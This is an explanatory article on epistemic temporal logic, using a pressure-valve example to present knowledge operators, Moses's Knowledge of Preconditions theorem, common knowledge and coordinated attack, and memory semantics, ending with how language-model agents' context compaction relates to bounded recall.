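# Epistemic temporal logic and rules that let an agent act only on what it knows

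## What it means for an agent to know something at a moment

Epistemic temporal logic is a formal language for describing what an agent knows and how that changes over time. It combines a logic of knowledge with a logic of time, and computer scientists use it to state requirements that concern an agent's information as well as its actions, such as "Open the valve only if you know the pipe is safe."

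Two maintenance agents each stand in front of a valve on a pipe that may or may not be under pressure. One, the reader, looks at a pressure gauge, sees that it shows "low", and opens the valve. The other, the guesser, opens the valve without looking. Neither pipe is under pressure, so both valves are safe to open, but only the reader knew that its valve was safe.

A log of events may not show the difference between the two agents. Suppose it records the pressure in the pipe, the gauge's display and the position of the valve at each step. The two agents' logs are then identical, because the gauge shows "low" whether or not anyone looks at it. Recording each glance at the gauge would distinguish these two agents, but it would not work in general. A glance at a gauge stuck on "low" gives an agent no information about the pressure, yet on a day when the stuck gauge happens to be right, the log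 is the same as it would be with a working gauge. The two cases differ in what the gauge would have shown if the pipe had been under pressure, and that belongs to a different history from the one in the log.

Halpern's *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications* describes a knowledge base that must answer "Yes" if it knows a statement is true, "No" if it knows the statement is false, and "I don't know" otherwise. Looking at one run of the program isn't enough to check whether its answers follow this instruction, because what it knows depends on all the runs that could have occurred. A definition of knowledge therefore has to start from the set of all possible runs.

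### Runs, points and local states

A *run* is one possible complete history of the agent and its environment. Formally, it is a function r that assigns to each time t = 0, 1, 2, … a global state r(t), which describes everything relevant at that time. A *point* is a pair (r, t) of a run and a time.

Each snapshot includes the agent's *local state*. In *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, Moses (2016) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the local state should contain the local information the agent may use when it chooses an action. That could be the present contents of its memory or a list of everything it has observed, and a later section discusses the choice between them. The rest of the snapshot, such as the pressure in a pipe or a message in transit between machines, belongs to the environment.

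The *trace* of a run records only which basic propositions hold at each step, not what the agent has taken in. An *interpreted system* consists of a set of runs, local states for each agent, and a rule that fixes which basic facts hold at each point. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) identifies a system with its set of possible runs, so every assumption about the setting is expressed by including or excluding runs. For instance, if messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, the set contains runs with arbitrarily long delays.

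### The pipe, step by step

In the maintenance agent example, the pipe is either under pressure or not at step 0, and it stays that way until step 3. In every run, the plant vents the pipe at step 3, and the pressure remains off from then on. The gauge is readable only at step 1, when it always shows "low" if the pressure is off and "high" if it is on. At every other step it is blank. Opening the valve is safe if and only if the pressure is off at that step, and opening it changes neither the pressure nor the gauge.

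The proposition *off* is true exactly when the pressure is off. If an agent follows a fixed rule about when to open the valve, there are exactly two runs, L and H, one for each way the pipe can start.

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run L: pressure | off | off | off | off |
| Run L: gauge | blank | "low" | blank | blank |
| Run H: pressure | on | on | on | off |
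| Run H: gauge | blank | "high" | blank | blank |

### The truth condition for K

The formula K φ stands for "the agent knows φ". Its truth condition is this:

K φ is true at the point (r, t) if and only if φ is true at every point (r′, t′) of the system where the agent has the same local state as at (r, t).

With several agents, the operator has a subscript showing which agent's local state is used. The times t and t′ can differ, because an agent without a clock may be unable to tell one step from another. An agent knows a fact exactly when it holds at every point the agent cannot tell apart from the present one.

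At (L, 0), the first step of run L, the gauge is blank and the agent has seen nothing yet. Its local state is the same at (H, 0), where the pressure is on, so K(off) is false at (L, 0) even though *off* is true there. At (L, 1), the gauge shows "low". It never shows "low" in run H, so every point where the agent has the same local state is in run L, where the pressure is always off. K(off) is therefore true at (L, 1). Both results hold whether or not the agent remembers earlier readings. From step 2 on, the gauge is blank again, and whether K(off) is true depends on what the agent remembers.

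The same model can represent the guesser, which has a step counter but no access to the gauge. The guesser always opens the valve at step 1, while the reader does so only if the gauge reads "low". In run L, the trace is the same for both agents, with no pressure at any step and the valve opened at step 1. But the guesser has the same local state at (L, 1) as at (H, 1), where the pressure is on. K(off) is therefore false for the guesser at (L, 1), although it is true for the reader there. The agents differ in their local states and in what they do in run H, but the trace of run L shows neither difference.

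### Adding time

Temporal operators let a formula refer to other steps of the same run. G φ, "always φ", is true at a point if φ holds there and at every later step. F φ, "eventually φ", is true if φ holds there or at some later step. φ U ψ, "φ until ψ", is true if ψ holds now or later and φ holds at every step from the current one until then. At (H, 0), for example, F off is true and G off is false, and "not off until off" is true because the pressure stays on until the venting.

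*Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time* uses these readings, in which the future includes the present. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic*, philosophers tend to use a strict version of "until" that covers only later steps, while computer scientists usually include the present. The choice matters for a safety rule. At step 2 of run H, a strict "always off" would be true because the pressure is off at every step from 3 onwards, but an agent that opened the valve at step 2 would open it under pressure.

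A temporal operator refers to points in one run, whereas K refers to every point, in any run, that looks the same to the agent, so the order in which they are combined matters. K(F off), "the agent knows that the pressure will be off at some time", is true at every point of the pipe system. The venting happens in every run, so F off holds everywhere, and the agent knows this without the gauge, even if it has just read "high". F(K off), "the agent will at some time know that the pressure is off", is a stronger condition. It is true at (L, 0), because the agent reads "low" one step later. In run H the gauge never shows "low", and whether the agent ever knows that the pressure is off depends on whether it can keep track of the steps.

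A more practical combination appears in Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes on monitoring systems while they run. Bollig wants an observer that cannot see errors directly to find out about them all the same. The requirement is that, always, if an error occurs then eventually the observer knows that one has occurred:

G(e → F K P e)

Here e means "an error occurs now" and P means "now or at some earlier time". One of Bollig's systems meets the requirement because each error leads, two steps later, to a permanent change in a signal the observer can see, and the signal never changes otherwise. In another system, the visible signal always stays the same, whether or not an error occurs, so the observer never learns anything.

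### Where the definition comes from

The idea that knowing something means having ruled out every alternative is older than its use in computing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) traces the formal study of knowledge to work by the philosopher G. H. von Wright in 1951, and treats Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) as the field's foundational text. Hintikka read "a knows φ" as "φ is true in every possible world compatible with a's information". Halpern and Moses applied this idea to networks of computers, first in a 1984 conference paper. They observed that engineers already reasoned informally in such terms. For example, once the sender receives an acknowledgement, it *knows* that the packet has arrived and can discard its copy. But the official proofs that protocols worked did not mention knowledge. Halpern and Moses replaced Hintikka's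 worlds with points and his knowers with processors, which made it possible to prove theorems about what had been informal talk. On the temporal side, Hans Kamp introduced "until" in his 1968 doctoral thesis, and Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic, the logic of single runs, in 1977. Linear temporal logic with K added is called KLTL. The standard account of interpreted systems is *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995), by Ronald Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Moshe Vardi. Later work still relies on it heavily. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, for example, takes nearly all of its basic definitions from the book.

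### Knowledge ascribed from outside

Under the truth condition, what an agent knows depends only on its local state and the set of runs. An outside observer who has the set of runs can work out what the agent knows, but the agent need not be aware of it or compute anything. Moses gives the extreme example of a bedside lamp. A switch in the OFF position "knows" that the lamp is not lit, because the lamp is not lit in any run while the switch is off. If any run of the system contains a burnt-out bulb or some other fault, a switch in the ON position does not know that the lamp is lit.

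This definition departs from ordinary usage. Even a lamp switch can know things, and an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, however long it would take to work out. Halpern and Moses accept that "know" has no single correct meaning for a processor. They suggest that for some purposes one might say it knows only what is explicitly in its database, and that for others one should take its computing power into account. Unlike these stricter definitions, the broad one marks the limit of what the agent's information could support. Suppose an agent keeps its complete history and still does not know, in this sense, that the pressure is off. Then some possible history fits everything it has ever observed and has the pressure on, and no reasoning could rule that history out. A later section discusses whether a learned agent uses the information it has.

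Two properties follow from the truth condition. First, whatever an agent knows is true, because the present point is among the points that the agent cannot distinguish from the present one. Logicians use this property to separate knowledge from belief. An agent that was confident the pressure was off, and was wrong, did not know it. Second, the agent knows whether it knows something, because K φ depends only on its local state and so has the same truth value at all the points it cannot tell apart. If the agent knows that the pipe is safe, it knows that it knows this, and if it does not know, it knows that it does not. This is convenient for an agent that has to decide whether to act or hold back, though again the agent has this information in principle and may never work it out.

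### One run in different systems

Because K depends on all the runs of a system, changing the set of runs can change what an agent knows in a run that is itself unchanged. In an example from Moses, Alice sends Bob a message at time 1 and he receives it at time 2. If the network can lose or delay messages, there is another run that looks the same to Alice but in which the message has not arrived by time 2, so at time 2 she does not know that Bob has it. But if the same run belongs to a system where every message arrives in exactly one step, Alice knows at time 2 that Bob has the message, even though she has received no reply.

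What an agent knows depends on the other agents' behaviour as much as on the network. In another of Moses's examples, four agents each hold a number and Agent 1 has to print the largest. Agent 1 holds 75 and hears from Agent 2 that Agent 2's value is 100. If Agent 2 is only reporting its own number, Agent 1 cannot rule out that Agent 3 holds 150. But if the agents form a line and pass values towards Agent 1, each sending on the larger of its own number and the one it received, that message is enough for Agent 1 to know that the maximum is 100. The message would also be enough if no agent's number could exceed 100.

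The same is true of the pipe example. If we add a third run, in which the pipe starts under pressure and the gauge sticks and shows "low" at step 1, then (L, 1) looks the same to the reader as a point at which the pressure is on. K(off) is therefore false at (L, 1), even though run L has not changed. If we instead delete run H from the original system, the pipe never starts under pressure in any run. K(off) is then true at step 0, before the gauge has shown anything, for both the reader and the guesser.

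By choosing which runs to include, a modeller settles much of what the agent knows. Whatever the agent knows is true at the points of the model, but it may be false in a real situation that the model leaves out. If gauges of this make sometimes stick and the modeller has left out the runs where they do, K(off) will be true in the model for every reading of "low", including a reading from a real pipe that is still under pressure.

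## Why a rule about facts already requires knowledge

A rule for the maintenance agent could read "Open the valve only if the pressure is off" or "Open the valve only if you know that the pressure is off." Both rules allow exactly the same agents if the first has to hold in every run and the agent's own information determines when it opens the valve. Moses proved the general result, the Knowledge of Preconditions theorem, which someone writing a specification can use to decide when to leave knowledge out. The second rule looks stricter when we consider only one run. In run L, for example, the guesser opens a valve on a safe pipe without knowing that the pipe is safe, so it seems to comply with the first rule and violate the second.

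### The theorem and its proof

A fact φ is a *necessary condition* for an action α in a system if φ is true at every point of the system where the agent performs α. This depends on what happens in the system's runs, not on what is physically possible. The guesser can open a valve under pressure, so the pressure being off is a necessary condition for its opening the valve only if it never opens the valve under pressure in any run.

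An action is *conscious* if the agent's local state determines whether the agent performs it, so an agent with the same local state at two points performs the action at both or at neither. Despite the name, the agent need not be aware of anything. Moses (2019) calls such actions "deterministic" in the lecture slides *Knowledge and Distributed Coordination*. If an agent follows a deterministic program and gets to move at every step, all its actions are conscious.

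By the theorem, if α is a conscious action and φ is a necessary condition for α, then K φ is also a necessary condition for α.

To prove it, suppose the agent performs α at the point (r, t).

1. Take any point (r′, t′) where the agent has the same local state as at (r, t).
2. Because α is conscious, the agent performs α at (r′, t′) too.
3. Because φ is a necessary condition for α, φ is true at (r′, t′).
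4. The same goes for every point that the agent cannot tell apart from (r, t), so K φ is true at (r, t).

In the pipe example, if an agent opens the valve without knowing that the pressure is off, then the pressure is on at some point that looks the same to the agent. The agent opens the valve there too, which breaks the plain rule.

The converse holds because whatever an agent knows is true. An agent that opens the valve only when it knows that the pressure is off never opens it under pressure. So for conscious actions, all the runs of a system obey the plain rule if and only if they all obey the knowledge rule, and the specifier can write the plain rule, which is shorter.

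The proof makes no assumptions about clocks, networks or the agent's inner workings, and the agent's program need not contain any test of knowledge. Moses concludes that engineers, even those who have never heard of the theorem, have to get the necessary information to the agent and make sure that the agent detects when it has enough to act.

### A cash machine, a maximum and the pipe

In one of Moses's examples, a bank requires its cash machines to pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has plenty, but when she tries to withdraw a modest sum, the machine cannot reach the bank and turns her down. Paying her would not have broken the rule, which concerns only the state of her account. But the machine's local state is the same as it would be if her account were empty, so a machine that paid her would also pay a customer without enough money in some other run. To serve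 customers like Alice when the line is down, the bank has to relax the rule or give the machine another source of information, such as a prepaid balance stored on the card.

The theorem also explains what the different solutions to the problem of printing the largest number have in common. Agent 1 may print a number only if it is the maximum, so in any correct solution with conscious printing, Agent 1 knows that the number is the maximum when it prints it. It can know this without collecting all the numbers, as the line of agents showed. But collecting all four numbers is not enough if Agent 1 cannot rule out a fifth agent with a larger number.

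Agent 1 can even learn the maximum from not receiving a message. Suppose each message takes exactly one step, all the agents start together, and each agent passes a value towards Agent 1 only if it is larger than any it has sent before. Agent 1 receives 100 at time 1 and nothing after that. If it knows that no agent is more than three links away, then at time 3 it knows that 100 is the maximum, because a larger number would have reached it by then. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) analyses what processes learn when a message does not come, and uses a version of the theorem for deterministic protocols in systems with a shared clock.

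In the pipe system, the reader obeys the plain rule in both runs, and when it opens the valve at (L, 1), it knows that the pressure is off. The guesser breaks the rule in run H. To obey it, an agent with a step counter but no gauge has to wait until step 3, when the plant has vented the pipe in every run. In run L, it waits two steps even though the pipe is safe the whole time. This delay, like Alice's wasted trip to the cash machine, happens because the rule allows no exceptions.

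### When the assumptions fail

The plain rule has to hold in every run of the system, not only in those that someone has tested. Suppose an engineer tests the guesser a hundred times, always on pipes that happen not to be under pressure. It never opens a valve under pressure in these tests, but that doesn't show that it knows anything about the pressure. Run H is still possible in the plant, and the guesser would open the valve there. Leaving run H out of the model would make K(off) true for the guesser, as in the earlier example, but it would not make the plant safer.

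For the same reason, a specification sometimes does need to mention knowledge. An inspector examining a single incident, such as run L with the guesser, can fault the guesser under the knowledge rule but not under the plain one. A later section compares the logics that can express such rules.

The theorem can also fail if the action depends on something other than the agent's local state. Suppose a mechanical interlock jams the valve whenever the pipe is under pressure, and the guesser pulls the lever at step 1 in every run. The valve then never opens under pressure, yet the guesser does not know at step 1 that the pressure is off. Opening the valve is not a conscious action here, because it depends on the interlock as well as on the guesser. Pulling the lever is a conscious action, but the guesser also does it when the pressure is on. An engineer who can install such an interlock may not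 need an agent that knows the pressure is off.

Something similar can happen in asynchronous systems, where an agent may be ready to act but cannot control when it gets its turn. Moses notes that the theorem as stated does not cover such systems, but variants of it do.

A modeller can also make a conscious action look as if it isn't conscious by leaving something out of the local state. Suppose a model of the reader omits the gauge reading that its program uses. The modelled local state is then the same at (L, 1) and (H, 1), but the reader opens the valve only at (L, 1). In this model the reader never breaks the plain rule, but it does not know that the pressure is off when it opens the valve. This is an error in the model, which does not follow Moses's rule of thumb for local states.

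### Agents that act at random

Now suppose that an agent with no access to the gauge opens the valve at step 1 with a probability of one in a hundred. Its local state no longer determines whether it opens the valve, so the action is not conscious, but the agent still cannot obey the plain rule without knowledge. It has the same local state at (H, 1) as at (L, 1), so it has the same chance of opening the valve at both points. In some run of the system it therefore opens the valve under pressure, and the same is true for any probability above zero.

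Zamir and Moses (2020) prove a general version of this result in *Probably Approximately Knowing*. They consider finite systems in which agents always know the time, every run has a positive probability, and the agent performs the action at most once per run. The fact φ must also be independent of the agent's random choice, given the agent's local state. Under these conditions, if φ is true with probability 1 when the agent performs the action, the agent's degree of belief in φ is 1 every time it does so. Since every run has a positive probability, a degree of belief of 1 means that φ holds in every run compatible with the agent's local state, so the agent knows φ.

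The independence condition holds for any *past-based* fact, one whose truth at a given time depends only on the history up to then. Whether the pressure is off now is past-based, but whether the agent is now opening the valve is not, because the history so far does not include the result of the coin toss. In an example from Zamir and Moses, an agent performs either α or another action, each with probability one half. "The agent is performing α" is trivially a necessary condition for α, but the agent's degree of belief in it when it performs α is only one half.

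Facts about the consequences of an action can cause the same trouble. Take the rule "Call a technician only if one will come", and suppose that technicians come exactly when someone calls them. An agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to call never breaks the rule. But in the local state where it tosses the coin, it does not know whether it will call, so it does not know that a technician will come.

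One way around this is to have the agent toss the coin first, record the result in its local state, and then act. The action is then conscious, and the original theorem applies to every fact, including facts about the future. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) set up their model this way in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, making each process's coin tosses part of its local state. All of this concerns rules that the agent must never break. A later section covers rules that allow a small probability of error.

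### Acting at the same time

Suppose a second agent, B, stands at another valve at the far end of the pipe, and the plant requires that the two valves open at the same step or not at all. Each agent's action is then a necessary condition for the other's. By the theorem, each agent must know that the other is opening its valve, but they need much more than that.

A fact is *common knowledge* in a group if everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In symbols, K_A φ, K_B K_A φ, K_A K_B K_A φ and so on are all true, for every sequence of agents in the group. Moses proves that if a group's actions are conscious and can only occur together, any necessary condition for one of the actions is common knowledge in the group whenever the group acts.

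The proof applies the original theorem repeatedly. Call the first agent A and the second B. Since neither valve opens without the other, any necessary condition for A to open its valve is also necessary for B to open its own, and vice versa. "The pressure is off" is a necessary condition for A, so by the theorem K_A(off) is too. K_A(off) is therefore also necessary for B, and applying the theorem to B adds K_B K_A(off). This condition is also necessary for A, and repeating these steps builds any chain of agents, however long.

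Moses applies the result to the *firing squad* problem, in which all the agents must fire at the same time, and only after at least one of them has received a "go" message from outside. Firing can represent any joint action, such as changing every copy of a database at once. The agents can fire only when it is common knowledge that a "go" message has arrived. Members of a group always gain common knowledge at the same moment, so the agents can all fire as soon as they have it, and no correct protocol lets them fire sooner.

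Common knowledge can be impossible to get. Suppose that only A can see the gauge, and that it talks to B over a radio that may lose any message. Then no exchange of messages after A reads "low" can ensure that the two agents safely open their valves together at step 2. Suppose one could, and take a run in which both valves open. If the last message to get through had been lost instead, its sender couldn't have told the difference and would still have opened its valve, so the other agent would have had to open its valve too. Removing the messages one by one leads to a run in which B opens its valve without having heard anything. But B would have the same local state if the gauge had shown "high" and the radio had lost every message, so in that run it would open its valve under pressure.

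By step 3, the plant has vented the pipe in every run. If both agents have step counters, it is then common knowledge that the pressure is off, so they can open their valves together without exchanging messages.

The radio example is a version of the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray formalised in 1978. According to Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable. The proof covers deterministic programs. If the processes may toss coins and accept a small risk of disagreement, George Varghese and Nancy Lynch's algorithm keeps that risk to 1/R, where R is the number of rounds of messages, so the risk is still 1 percent with a hundred rounds. One process draws a secret number at random, and every process tracks its "information level", an integer that depends on which messages have got through. The processes disagree only if the secret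 number matches one particular level, and whoever is deleting the messages cannot see the number. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum show that the information levels correspond to finite levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows", and they raise the earlier lower bound on the risk from 1/(R + 1) to 1/R, which matches the algorithm.

### Acting in order

Agents need much less knowledge to act one after another. Suppose a second agent may cut into the pipe only after the reader has opened the valve. When it cuts, it must know that the reader has opened the valve, and the reader opens the valve only if it knows that the pressure is off. The second agent must therefore know that the reader knows the pressure is off. Knowledge about another agent's knowledge is *nested* knowledge.

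Moses's theorem for ordered actions covers a line of agents 1, 2, …, k, in which each agent acts only if the one before it has already acted or is acting at the same step. Their actions must be conscious, and each agent must remember that it has acted, which takes only one bit. If φ is a necessary condition for the first action and stays true once it is true, then K_j … K_2 K_1 φ is a necessary condition for agent j's action.

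The proof takes the agents in order. Agent 1 acts only if it knows φ, and it continues to know φ afterwards because φ stays true and the agent remembers acting. Agent 2 acts only after agent 1 has acted, so agent 1's knowing φ is a necessary condition for agent 2's action. By the original theorem, agent 2 must therefore know that agent 1 knows φ. The same argument applies to each later agent. If φ could become false again, agent 1 might know φ when it acts but no longer know φ when agent 2 acts.

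Over the unreliable radio, the second agent can cut once it receives a single message from the reader saying that it has opened the valve. If the radio loses the message, the second agent waits, and nobody breaks a rule. This is a good reason to require agents to act in a strict order rather than simultaneously wherever the task permits. Moses, citing a 1986 result of K. Mani Chandy and Jayadev Misra, explains that agents in asynchronous systems can gain nested knowledge of a new fact only if a chain of messages passes through them in the right order. With clocks and limits on delivery times, agents can also gain this knowledge through other patterns of communication.

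The theorems can help design protocols as well as rule them out. In the *consensus* problem, each process starts with a 0 or a 1, some processes may crash, and the rest must agree on a value that at least one process started with. A process may decide on 0 only if some process started with 0, so by the theorem it must know that one did. Armando Castañeda, Yannai Gonczarowski and Moses designed a protocol in which each process decides on 0 as soon as it knows this. A process may then decide on 1 only if no active process knows of a 0, so by the same theorem it must know that none does. Moses reports that no other protocol always decides at least as fast as this one and sometimes faster.

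Necessary conditions of this kind do not guarantee that a task is possible. In *Knowledge in multi-robot systems*, Cignarale, Felber and Hummes Flores (2025) derive conditions on the knowledge of a team of robots that are sufficient for exploring an area, or for gathering approximately in one place.

### Knowing enough to carry out a plan

Researchers in AI planning had used the term "knowledge preconditions" for a different problem, whether an agent knows enough to carry out a plan. The standard example is opening a safe. Anyone with normal abilities can physically dial the combination, which will open the safe, but a person who doesn't know the combination cannot use this plan. Moore (1980), in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, credits John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes with being the first in AI to notice the problem, in 1969. McCarthy and Hayes suggested that a person can always dial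 their own idea of the combination, and that the plan works if that idea is right. Moore objected that their test for whether an action is feasible was too weak. If the combination is 11-22-33, anyone who can work a dial can dial those numbers, so by their test anyone could open the safe.

The planning programs of the time kept a separate list of preconditions for each action. One could add "knows the combination" to the list for opening safes and "knows the number" to the list for making phone calls, but nothing would connect the two. Moore replaced such entries with the single principle that an agent can achieve a goal by an action only if it knows which action to take. Someone who knows how to dial combinations knows which action "dial the combination of this safe" describes once they know which safe is meant and what its combination is. There must be a particular combination that the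 agent knows will open the safe, and knowing only that some combination opens it isn't enough.

A plan can also include steps to get the missing knowledge, such as reading the combination from a piece of paper. In Moore's example of testing a solution with litmus paper, an agent can learn from the colour whether the solution is acid only if it knows that the test has taken place and how the colour depends on the acidity. Someone who walks in later and sees red paper on the table learns only that the paper is red. Morgenstern's *Knowledge Preconditions for Actions and Plans* (1987) examines what an agent needs to know to carry out a plan made of several actions, which depends on what it needs to know for the parts.

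Whether an agent can follow a plan also depends on how well it reasons. In *Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus*, an agent has to find a treasure behind one of two doors. Its plan is to look through a window and then go through the door that leads to the treasure. An agent that can think ahead can use what it sees to pick the door, but a simpler one needs explicit instructions for each thing it might see.

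Moses's theorem and Moore's question can lead to opposite conclusions about the same agent. Suppose the valve on the pipe has a combination lock. An agent that has read "low" but lacks the combination knows that opening the valve would be safe, but not how to open it. An agent that has the combination but has not seen the gauge can open the valve at any time, although the plain rule forbids it to at step 1. A lock may therefore stop an agent that would have opened the valve safely, but not one that has the combination and ignores the gauge.

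## Choosing what the agent is taken to remember

The modeller has to decide how much of an agent's past to include in its local state. This choice affects whether the agent reading the gauge on the pipe still knows that the pressure is off after the gauge goes blank.

### Five kinds of memory

At each step the agent makes an observation. An agent watching the pipe observes the gauge's display, which is blank, "low" or "high". In *Symbolic Model Checking Algorithms for Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, Huang and van der Meyden build local states from observations in four ways. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Yu (2020) add a fifth in *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic under Bounded Recall*.

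- *Observational semantics*: the local state is the current observation and nothing else.
- *Clock semantics*: the local state is the current observation and the time.
- *Synchronous perfect recall*: the local state is the full sequence of observations from step 0 to now. The length of the sequence tells the agent the time.
- *Asynchronous perfect recall*: the local state is the same sequence with consecutive repetitions removed, so that x x y y x x x becomes x y x. The agent remembers every change in what it observed, but it notices time passing only when its observation changes.
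- *Bounded recall*: the local state is the current observation and the k observations before it, for some fixed k. With k = 0, this is the observational semantics.

The table shows where K(off) is true in the pipe system. It leaves out steps 0 to 2 of run H, where the pressure is on and no agent can know that it is off.

| | (L, 0) | (L, 1) | (L, 2) | (L, 3) | (H, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | no | yes | no | no | no |
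| Clock | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Synchronous perfect recall | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Asynchronous perfect recall | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Bounded recall, k = 1 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The observational agent cannot tell one blank display from another, and the display is blank at (H, 0), where the pressure is on. The only time it knows that the pressure is off is therefore while the gauge shows "low". The clock agent cannot tell (L, 2) from (H, 2), but at step 3 the pressure is off in both runs, so from then on it knows that the pressure is off. With synchronous perfect recall, the agent's record at (L, 2) is "blank, low, blank", which never occurs in run H, so the agent keeps the knowledge it gained at step 1.

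The asynchronous agent also remembers "low". In run H, however, its record is "blank, high, blank" at step 2 and never changes after that. It cannot tell that step 3 has come, so it never learns of the venting. The clock agent does learn of it, but forgets "low" in run L, so neither kind of memory is better than the other at every point.

Remembering one earlier observation happens to be enough here. At step 2 the agent still has "low", and at step 3 it has two blanks in a row, which it never has before the venting. If the plant vented the pipe at step 4 instead, the agent would also have two blanks at (H, 3), where the pipe is under pressure, so at step 3 of run L it would no longer know what it knew at step 2. Belardinelli and colleagues give a similar example in which a train gives up its request to enter a tunnel after waiting three time steps. Whether their specification holds depends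 on how many steps the train can remember, and a window of five is enough for it to recall how long it has waited.

### What more memory adds

The full sequence of observations determines all the other local states in the list. An agent with synchronous perfect recall therefore knows every plain fact about the world that it would know under any of the other semantics. This does not hold for facts about its own ignorance. At (L, 2), the clock agent knows that it does not know the pressure is off. With perfect recall, the agent knows the pressure is off, so the claim that it does not know this is false.

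An agent with synchronous perfect recall never has to reconsider a run that it has ruled out. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* explains that if such an agent cannot tell two runs apart at one step, it could not tell them apart at the step before either. Once it knows that something has happened, it will always know it. Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, describe a system in which a hidden fault changes the visible signal for one step, after which the signal returns to normal permanently. An observer with perfect recall knows from that step on that a fault has occurred, while an observer that sees only the current signal knows it just for that step.

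An agent with perfect recall can still lose knowledge of how things are *now*. Suppose we change the pipe system so that the plant may put the pipe back under pressure after step 1. At step 2, without a new observation of the pressure, the agent knows that it was off at step 1, but not that it is off now.

### How much the agent has to store

An agent can often match perfect recall without keeping its whole history. In the pipe example, the agent needs to store only one bit, which it sets when the gauge shows "low" and never clears. If the agent also has a step counter, it knows that the pressure is off at exactly the points where an agent with synchronous perfect recall would. Without the counter, it matches an agent with asynchronous perfect recall.

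A single agent in a world with finitely many states can work out what it knows about the current state by keeping a *possible-state set*, the set of states the system may be in given everything the agent has observed. After each step, the agent replaces every state in the set with that state's possible successors, then deletes those that do not fit the new observation. In the pipe example, the set starts with two states, one with the pressure on and one with it off. Reading "high" removes the second, and at step 3 the venting turns the remaining state into one with the pressure off. The agent knows a fact about the current state if the fact is true in every member of the set. A world with n states has at most 2ⁿ such sets, so a finite memory is always enough. Gammie (2025), in *Verified Synthesis of Knowledge-Based Programs in Finite Synchronous Environments*, gives a computer-checked proof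 that this method works for an agent whose program tests what it knows. *Changing Observations in Epistemic Temporal Logic* (2018) extends the method to agents whose means of observation change during a run.

A set of current states is not enough to track facts about the past. After a hidden fault, for example, the system may return to the same state as if nothing had happened, so the set doesn't show whether a fault occurred. Bollig and colleagues solve this by pairing each state in the set with a finite record of the part of the past that the formula mentions.

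In other cases no finite memory is enough. *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time* points out that perfect recall, taken literally, requires an unbounded number of local states, since an agent may have infinitely many different histories. With one agent and a finite world, storing only the set of possible states avoids the problem. But if a warehouse can hold any number of crates, an agent that sees crates arrive and leave must count them to know when the warehouse is empty, and a fixed number of bits cannot hold every count. With several agents, finite memory can be insufficient even in a finite world, because what one agent knows about another depends on what the other has observed. Gammie cites a 1996 theorem of Ron van der Meyden showing that programs that test the agents' knowledge under synchronous perfect recall cannot always run on finite memory. They can,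 for example, if the programs are deterministic and the agents communicate only by broadcast, so that everyone learns the same things at the same time.

### Two ways to choose wrongly

Suppose an engineer writes the program "At step 2, open the valve if the gauge showed 'low' at step 1" and checks it in a model with synchronous perfect recall. The program passes because the agent in the model opens the valve only in run L, where it knows that the pressure is off. The real agent has a clock but loses each reading after one step. At step 2 its local state is the same in both runs, so it cannot open the valve in run L alone. The engineer has certified an agent that no longer has the reading when it acts. An inspector can make the same mistake by seeing "low" at step 1 in a single log and assuming that the agent still had the reading at step 2.

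Now suppose that the agent does keep its readings, but the engineer models it with clock semantics. K(off) is then false at (L, 2), so the knowledge rule makes the agent wait until step 3, although its record already shows that the pipe is safe. Under the observational semantics, an agent that missed its chance at step 1 could never open the valve. Such delays waste time, but they don't put the valve's operator at risk. For a rule of the form "act only if you know", an engineer who is unsure should therefore assume less memory. This usually also reduces the computation needed to check the rule, as a later section explains.

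For secrecy the advice is the reverse. If a visitor must never know that a fault has occurred, and the model gives the visitor too little memory, a system may pass verification even though a visitor who takes notes could work out that there was a fault. This is why, as Belardinelli and colleagues mention, security analysts normally assume that an intruder remembers every message.

### The memory of a language-model agent

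A language-model agent chooses each action based on the text in its context window, the limited text the model can take as input. By Moses's rule of thumb, this text is the agent's local state, including any stored notes that the surrounding software has retrieved. A file that the agent could open but has not opened is not part of its local state.

When a long task outgrows the context window, the software has to shorten the history, which is called *compaction*. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this. None exactly matches any of the five semantics, but each is closer to one of them than to the others.

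| Design | Local state | Nearest semantics |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping everything | Every turn so far | Perfect recall, synchronous only if the entries show the time |
| Truncation | The last few turns | Bounded recall |
| Clearing old tool results | All the agent's requests to its tools, but only the recent results | Bounded recall of observations, with a longer memory of its own actions |
| Summarising | A summary and the turns since | A finite memory, like the stored bit, but with a model choosing what to keep |
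| Memory store | Recent turns and retrieved notes | Bounded recall plus stored bits from any earlier time |

If the reader's software cleared old tool results, the reader would know at step 2 that it had looked at the gauge, but not what the gauge had shown.

Recent experiments on compaction mostly measure the loss of instructions rather than sensor readings. Truncation behaves much as bounded recall would predict. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put an instruction at the start of a history of about 100,000 tokens and kept only the last five turns. The instruction almost never survived. In coding sessions where the instructions came from real bug reports, 17.5 percent survived, because the agent sometimes restated an instruction as it worked, which put it within the last five turns.

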